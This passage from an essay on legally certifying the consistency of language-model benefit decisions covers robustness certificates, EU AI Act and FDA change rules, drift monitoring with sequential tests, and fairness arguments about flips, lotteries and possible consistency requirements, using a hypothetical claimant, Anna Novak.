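For small neural networks, software can prove such guarantees by following a whole range of inputs through the network's calculations. According to *Lumos*, this fails for large language models because the calculations become too big, the computed limits on the output become too loose to be useful, and the software needs the model's weights, which vendors of closed models don't release.

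Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by changing how the system decides. In a simple version, a program hides most of the words at random, runs the model on the rest, repeats this many times with different words hidden, and takes the most common answer. Suppose a file has 20 words and the program leaves four visible each time. If someone changes one word, the change can matter only when that word is visible, which happens 20 percent of the time. The share of "accept" answers can therefore move by at most 20 points. If it was above 70 percent, it stays above 50 percent, and "accept" remains the most common answer.

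In general, if $n$ is the number of words, $s$ the number left visible and $d$ the number changed, the share can move by at most

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

In the example, that is 37 points for two changed words and 51 points for three. At three words, the guarantee fails even if every answer was originally "accept".

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by replacing words with synonyms instead of hiding them, and by discarding versions whose meaning had shifted. It used 1,000 altered versions of each text. With GPT-3.5, an old model, the certificates covered an average of 1.6 changed words in short film reviews, 3.5 in news items and 1.2 in school mathematics problems.

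Those distances are tiny compared with a real rewording. Turning Novak's full sentences into notes changes most of the words and shortens the text, while this kind of certificate covers only one-for-one replacements. Changing "33" to "12" replaces a single word, but the decision should change under many versions of the rule. A distance counted in words therefore excludes harmless rewordings and includes changes that should alter the decision. Formally certifying paraphrase consistency would require a measure of distance that matched legal equivalence, and no such measure exists.

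Exact guarantees are more realistic for repeat consistency. *BEAVER* (2025) adds up the probabilities of a model's possible outputs for one prompt. Suppose it has covered 97 percent of the total probability for Novak's file, and answers that accept her account for 78 percent of the total. Her true chance of acceptance must then be between 78 and 81 percent, so two runs would reach different decisions 31 to 34 percent of the time. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and its developers tested it on five open models. The guarantee covers only the exact prompt, so it would no longer apply to Novak's file if a caseworker added a comma.

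### Which changes need a new assessment?

If the agency had to repeat the full assessment after every small fix, it might put off correcting mistakes. European and American rules both deal with this by letting a provider plan some changes in advance.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or modifies the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

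A provider can therefore correct a spelling mistake in the refusal letter without a new assessment. It is less clear whether replacing the model requires one. The European Commission's *Article 43* expressly exempts pre-determined changes, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. A system built on a fixed snapshot doesn't, so its provider would have to argue that it had "foreseen or planned" the replacement. CERRE, a think tank whose work on this received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, considers a new model pushed out by a vendor a gray area. The Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

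Replacing a model might not count as a substantial modification, even if the new model reversed many decisions. Article 15 concerns performance, so if the old and new models were equally accurate, the provider could argue that compliance was unaffected. CERRE suggests that the guidelines include quantitative thresholds where feasible. A maximum flip rate between versions would be an obvious one.

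An outsider might not check the provider's reasoning either. Under the text of Article 43 on the Commission's website, providers of benefits systems assess their own systems, without an independent body. The EU amended the article in 2026, and the website doesn't show the changes yet. An agency that substantially modifies a vendor's system becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

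The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter procedure for medical devices that use AI. Its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes, their impact, and how it will develop, test and introduce them. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device. According to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each, provided it makes them exactly as authorized.

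Novak's agency could write a similar plan. The plan might allow a newer snapshot from the same vendor if the system passes all six tests again and officials find more corrections than new errors among the changed decisions. A new kind of claim or new guidance on good cause would need a full assessment. The plan should also cover supporting tools. CERRE describes a hospital where an update makes one system's risk scores more accurate but disrupts another system that relies on them. At the agency, a better tool for summarizing claimants' letters could disrupt an unchanged decision model.

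### Watching for drift

To monitor the system, the agency could take 50 live claims a week, have officials confirm a rewording of each, and run both versions. The pass marks allow an overall flip rate of up to 1.9 percent, so the agency wants an alarm if the rate rises above 2 percent. But an ordinary weekly statistical test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would have a 93 percent chance of raising at least one in a year.

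Sequential tests solve this problem because they remain valid however often the tester checks the results. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) gives a simple one for paraphrases. If the first $t$ comparisons include no flips, the lower limit on consistency is $\eta^{1/t}$, where $\eta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\eta$ at 5 percent, this is the same limit as a one-off test gives when it finds no flips. But the first flip reduces the limit to zero, so the test is useless for a system that is allowed a few flips.

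The agency could instead keep a running score that starts at 1. It compares how well a flip rate of 5 percent and a rate of 2 percent explain the results. After $f$ flips in $t$ comparisons, the score is

$$M_t=\left(\frac{0.05}{0.02}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.98}\right)^{t-f}$$

Each flip multiplies the score by 2.5, and each matching pair lowers it by about 3 percent. If the true flip rate stays at or below 2 percent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the agency checks it after every claim.

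After months without trouble, the score would be so low that it would take a long time to reach the alarm level after a real change. The agency can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but it then needs a higher alarm level. At a level of 2,600, false alarms would be at least a year apart on average. A rise in the flip rate to 5 percent would typically take about ten weeks to detect, and a rise to 10 percent would take less than three. To get faster warnings, the agency has to pay officials to check more rewordings.

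### Who is building this?

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that member states had approved the standard on quality management and that a draft on logging was open for comment until August 20. It did not list a companion part on accuracy and robustness, the one most relevant to Article 15. The draft on logging could at least help agencies keep the records needed for a rerun.

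*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes something closer to the certificate described here. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, the US bank supervisor, and now works at MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Each deployed agent would have a profile stating how autonomously it works, where it is used, what actions it may take and what controls apply. The profile covers the bank's whole configuration, so a vendor's test of the underlying model is not enough.

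Before testing, a bank would set minimum results, called floors. Failing a critical floor would block the profile, however good the average. At the first level of assurance, the bank describes its own agent. At the second, it also tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. Each profile expires after a set period, one month in both worked examples, and lists the changes that cancel it, including a model change that could alter tested behavior.

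The draft recommends measuring consistency across equivalent inputs but sets no required level. Neither of its worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, limits how often the agent's answers may change across such inputs. A bank could therefore hold a profile at the highest level for an agent that often changed its recommendation when someone reworded the alert. Hsu and colleagues also have not yet decided who would qualify as an independent assessor.

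The nearest existing certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Accredited auditors check whether an organization has suitable policies and processes, but as Hsu and colleagues point out, the certificate does not cover the behavior of any particular agent. For courts, researchers have proposed a framework for independently auditing and certifying language models that assist judges, with tests for each area of law, but it is not a working scheme.

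### Could a certified system still be unstable?

A developer who knows the reference cases can adjust the prompt until the system passes them. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true flip rate of 1 percent, on 299 claims. Each prompt has about a 5 percent chance of producing no flips. If the results were independent, at least one prompt would pass by luck 64 percent of the time.

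The agency can keep part of the test set secret and replace it regularly. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) offers a correction for developers who use the test set to choose among prompts. They have to fix the list of candidate prompts first, then divide the accepted chance of error among the candidates. With 20 prompts, each would need 597 claims without a flip instead of 299.

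Live claims may also differ from the reference set. A flood could bring thousands of claims from people whose phones stopped working, or caseworkers could start dictating their notes. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measured a similar problem. Its method returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90 percent of the time. When an outside program reworded the test questions but the calibration stayed the same, the sets included the right answer 85.5 percent of the time on one dataset and 89.1 percent on another. The drop can be small, but the agency would have to test its own system to find out. If it sampled live claims every week, it would detect such a change within weeks, and in the meantime it could send unfamiliar kinds of claim to a person.

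Unannounced changes that a vendor makes to a model or the software around it are harder to deal with. The agency can require a fixed snapshot of the model and turn off automatic upgrades, but neither stops the vendor from changing its safety filter. The agency can also run a few hundred reference claims every night and suspend the certificate if the decisions shift by more than chance would explain. This would catch large changes quickly but could miss one that affected only a rare kind of claim. An agency that can't accept that risk needs to run an open model on its own machines.

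Finally, the organization that has to justify a decision may not have the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, reports that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. After an update, they may be unable to tell which configuration produced a disputed decision. An agency has the most power to fix this before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy a system that doesn't record these details. If it waits until Novak appeals, the vendor may not have the records.

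## Should the law set a required level of consistency?

The law has good reason to require almost perfect consistency where a rule settles the case. Where the rule leaves the answer open, as "good cause" often does, sending a case to a person when the model's answers vary would probably help claimants more than capping how often they vary. Most of the arguments for and against a required level predate AI and concern judges who decide different people's cases. Some of them lead to different conclusions when one model decides the same person's case twice.

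### The case for a requirement

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a government rules by law only if its officials follow the rules it has announced. Otherwise, people cannot use the rules to decide what to do. Suppose Anna Novak is in the ward on day 29, wondering whether to borrow a phone and call the agency. According to the agency's leaflet, good cause excuses a late report, but if its system accepts stays like hers as good cause on only 70 percent of runs, no lawyer can tell her whether she needs to call. Novak can protect herself by calling anyway, but the exception exists mainly for claimants who are too ill to do that.

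Predictability matters more in some areas of law than in others. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, argues that taxes should be predictable because people need to work out what their activities will cost, but that there is no need to help criminals calculate their exact sentences in advance. Benefits seem closer to taxes, since claimants budget around them and do nothing wrong when, for example, they go into hospital.

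Consistency also matters to people who had made no plans that an unexpected decision could upset. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart wrote that applying a law justly means applying the same general rule to everyone it covers, without prejudice, interest or caprice. If a random draw decides between Novak and Grace Okafor, the agency is not prejudiced against either of them, but its decision is clearly capricious.

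Uniform decisions also make prejudice easier to rule out. A robber who gets 12 years when another robber got 10 in an identical case may suspect that the judge dislikes him. Marmor accepts this argument but thinks it is weak. He argues that published reasons and appeals usually reassure people better, and that a biased judge can almost always find a difference between two cases.

Both of Marmor's replies are less convincing when a model makes the decision. A rerun uses the same file, so there is no difference between the two cases. Published reasons are also worth less, since a model can write a persuasive letter for either outcome. Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that a model's explanation may not match what produced its decision, and that safeguards meant to keep officials candid, such as oaths of office and whistleblower protection, don't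 apply to models.

A consistency requirement is also practical, because flip tests can be run without knowing the correct answer. Lawyers who disagree about whether a patient with a phone by her bed has good cause can still agree that she shouldn't get both a yes and a no.

### Is "treat like cases alike" an empty rule?

Peter Westen, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that "treat like cases alike" has no content of its own. Two hospital stays, one in a ward with a phone and one in a ward without, are alike if "good cause" means serious illness but different if it means being unable to report. Only the rule can settle whether they are alike, and once it has, an official can decide both claims just by applying it. Westen concluded that the idea of equality is superfluous and so confusing that lawyers should stop using it. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike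 Cases Alike*, similarly calls the maxim largely useless without a criterion of likeness, though lawyers keep repeating it.

Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that Westen had proved only that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that people still need it because no other idea tells them that a difference in treatment matters. Christopher Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional maxim is circular, but describes a version that isn't, in which the way one person was treated counts as a reason in its own right.

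Half of Westen's argument doesn't apply when identical facts get different answers, because nobody needs a criterion to see that identical facts are alike. The other half still applies. If the agency's guidance accepts any stay that covers the deadline, refusing Novak is wrong, and she doesn't need to mention equality. Equality matters independently only if the rule allows either answer. Under the version of equality Peters describes, Novak could then argue that Okafor's acceptance is itself a reason to accept her.

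That reason may not be decisive. Strauss (2002) posed the question in the title of a working paper, *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, and Marmor's answer is "not always". Marmor imagines that any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate for the two robbers. The one who got 12 can't complain that his sentence is too harsh, only that it is harsher than the other man's. Marmor takes that complaint seriously, but thinks courts can have good reasons to decide similar cases differently. Doing so lets them find out how each approach works in practice and serve communities with different preferences.

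Neither of these reasons excuses an unstable model. Treating similar claimants differently at random could make a good experiment, but Marmor points out that experiments are useless unless somebody monitors the results, and an agency that doesn't know its model is inconsistent won't be doing that. And when a model's answers vary because of rounding differences on a server, the variation doesn't reflect any community's preferences.

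### Can consistency make decisions less just?

In *Equality and Justice*, Hessick (2026) argues that pursuing equal treatment often results in less justice. The essay responds to the late Dan Markel, who believed that the US Constitution requires sentencing guidelines. Markel objected to discriminatory sentences, arbitrary ones (such as those based on the defendant's name) and random ones (such as those based on a coin flip).

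Hessick objects that rules written in advance always leave out some facts that matter. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is easy to apply, but it stays the same in sunshine and fog. A ban on unreasonable speed takes the weather into account, but drivers can't be sure how fast they may go. Hessick thinks flexible standards suit sentencing better, because the relevant facts rarely recur in the same combination.

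An agency under pressure to reduce flips could do what Hessick fears. Suppose its model applies "good cause" to 1,000 late claims, makes 60 mistakes, and flips on 8 percent of the claims between two runs. The agency then replaces the standard with a list of three acceptable excuses. The flips disappear, and a regulator that looked only at flips would record an improvement, but 90 people with good excuses that aren't on the list lose their benefit.

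This is a serious problem with one way of reducing flips, but it doesn't justify the flips. A flexible standard can consider everything in Novak's file and still give her the same answer in the morning and the afternoon. The Canadian law firm WeirFoulds describes the goal for tribunals as "consistency but not rigidity".

Some judges and scholars want to use language models as evidence of how ordinary people understand legal terms. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) object that this still requires discretionary choices, that applying legal terms is inherently a matter of values, and that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law lacks democratic legitimacy.

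A limit on flips could make that problem worse. An agency might comply by adopting whichever reading of "good cause" its model applies most consistently, and a vendor's training choices would then settle a question that belongs to the legislature or the courts. Tolerating random flips is not a solution, because they have no democratic legitimacy either. Officials should first publish what they take good cause to mean, and then test whether the system applies that reading consistently.

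### The same mistake everywhere

A perfectly consistent system makes the same mistakes every time. In 2016, Arkansas hired a company to build an algorithm that assessed how much care disabled people needed. According to The Regulatory Review, the algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". If it applied that logic every time, a flip test would not have detected the error.

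The harm can be greater when many organizations use the same system, as Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022. An applicant who falls foul of one employer's foolish hiring rule can apply elsewhere. If every employer buys the same software, she may have nowhere else to go. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, cite a report that over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring tools. They measure the problem with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects:

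$$\text{SER}=\mathbb{E}_i\left[\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[o_i^{(j)}=0\big]\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of decision-makers, $o_i^{(j)}$ is 0 if decision-maker $j$ rejects person $i$, and $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over everyone. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. If they share one consistent system, 10 percent of good applicants can't borrow from any of them, compared with 0.1 percent if the lenders' mistakes are independent.

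The law can require each lender's system to be consistent while leaving lenders free to use different systems. An applicant rejected by one lender may then still be approved by another, without any lender's decisions being random.

Novak has no such alternative, because only one agency pays her benefit. If the system is unstable, she might eventually be accepted if she keeps reapplying, but this favors people with the time and confidence to keep trying. An appeal to a person would protect her better against a repeated mistake.

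### Lotteries and flips

Jain and colleagues want to go further and randomize some decisions on purpose. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery respects both claims by giving each patient a chance. If their claims are unequal, the odds should reflect the difference. A simple version gives person $i$ a chance in each draw of

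$$w_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of that person's claim. If survival chances of 51 and 49 percent determine two patients' claims, they would have a 51 and a 49 percent chance of getting the kidney. Always choosing the first patient would leave the second with no chance at all because of a tiny difference.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is far stronger than the other. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. With 100 training places and 400 unemployed applicants, the 50 with the strongest claims would get places outright, and the next 100 would draw lots for the other 50. They tested this design on Swiss unemployment data from 2003. Without a lottery, about 63 percent of the places went to people who would otherwise have been out of work for at least a year. The partial lottery lowered that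 share by only about 0.8 percentage points, because the predictions were too uncertain to rank people in the middle reliably.

An unstable model resembles such a lottery in that it probably accepts strong claims more often than weak ones, but nobody with authority decided to use chance, and nobody told the claimants. Novak's odds may depend on how a caseworker typed her file. Her refusal letter also gives reasons, though the next run might have accepted her despite them, whereas the loser of a declared lottery can get a truthful explanation. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery partly because nothing guarantees that its results will match the strength of people's claims, and the same objection applies to a model's flips.

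Even a declared lottery would be wrong for Novak's claim. Jain and colleagues recommend lotteries for scarce goods, but they exclude criminal justice because courts must judge each defendant separately rather than in comparison with others. Late reports are similar, because accepting Okafor's excuse doesn't prevent Novak's from being accepted too.

### Four possible requirements

Suppose the agency decides 100,000 late-reporting claims a year by running the model once on each. For each of 90,000 claims, every run would give the same decision. The other 10,000 are close, and each run has an independent 70 percent chance of accepting each of them. The model therefore refuses about 3,000 close claims that another run would probably have accepted. Across all claims, two runs would give different decisions on about 4.2 percent.

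The table compares four requirements a law could impose. It assumes that the agency meets the limit on flips by taking a majority vote of nine runs, and that half of the people with a right to reruns use it.

| Requirement | Close claims refused without an official reading them | Close claims sent to officials | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate of at most 2 percent | 990 | 0 | Agency, in computing |
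| Publication of the flip rate | 3,000 | 0 | Claimants |
| Right to three reruns, then an official if any run differs | 1,540 | 1,460 | Claimants, who have to ask |
| Automatic referral if any of five runs differs | 24 | 8,300 | Agency, in staff time |

The nine-run vote lowers the flip rate to 1.8 percent, but it helps Novak only because the model accepts her claim on most runs. If the model accepted close claims on only 30 percent of runs, the vote would cut her chance of acceptance to about 10 percent, and the agency would still comply. The agency could also comply by refusing everyone, unless the law added the changed-fact test from the certification procedure.

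Publishing the flip rate costs little, but it doesn't change the decision on any claim. A single figure could even hurt Novak, because a court that saw a flip rate of 4.2 percent might assume that the refusal of her claim was reliable, although two runs on her file would disagree 42 percent of the time. The law should at least require a separate figure for close claims. Publication would be more useful in insurance, where customers can switch companies.

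Giving claimants a right to reruns uses little of the agency's computing time but puts most of the burden on claimants. In the example, 1,500 people never ask for a rerun, and another 40 ask but get three more refusals by chance. Someone who has just come out of hospital may be among the least likely to know about the right or use it.

Automatic referral protects people who don't know that a model was involved. At half an hour per file, officials would need about 4,150 hours a year to read the 8,300 claims, the work of two or three full-time staff. Taxpayers would pay for this, and the officials would sometimes disagree with one another. But a person would consider each claimant's excuse and could answer for the decision. I think that is worth the money when people could lose their income.

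A referral rule should require agencies to test reworded versions of each file as well as rerun the original. Deterministic software gives the same result whenever it reruns an identical file, so reruns alone would never lead to a referral. An agency could still reduce its officials' workload by writing clearer guidance on good cause.
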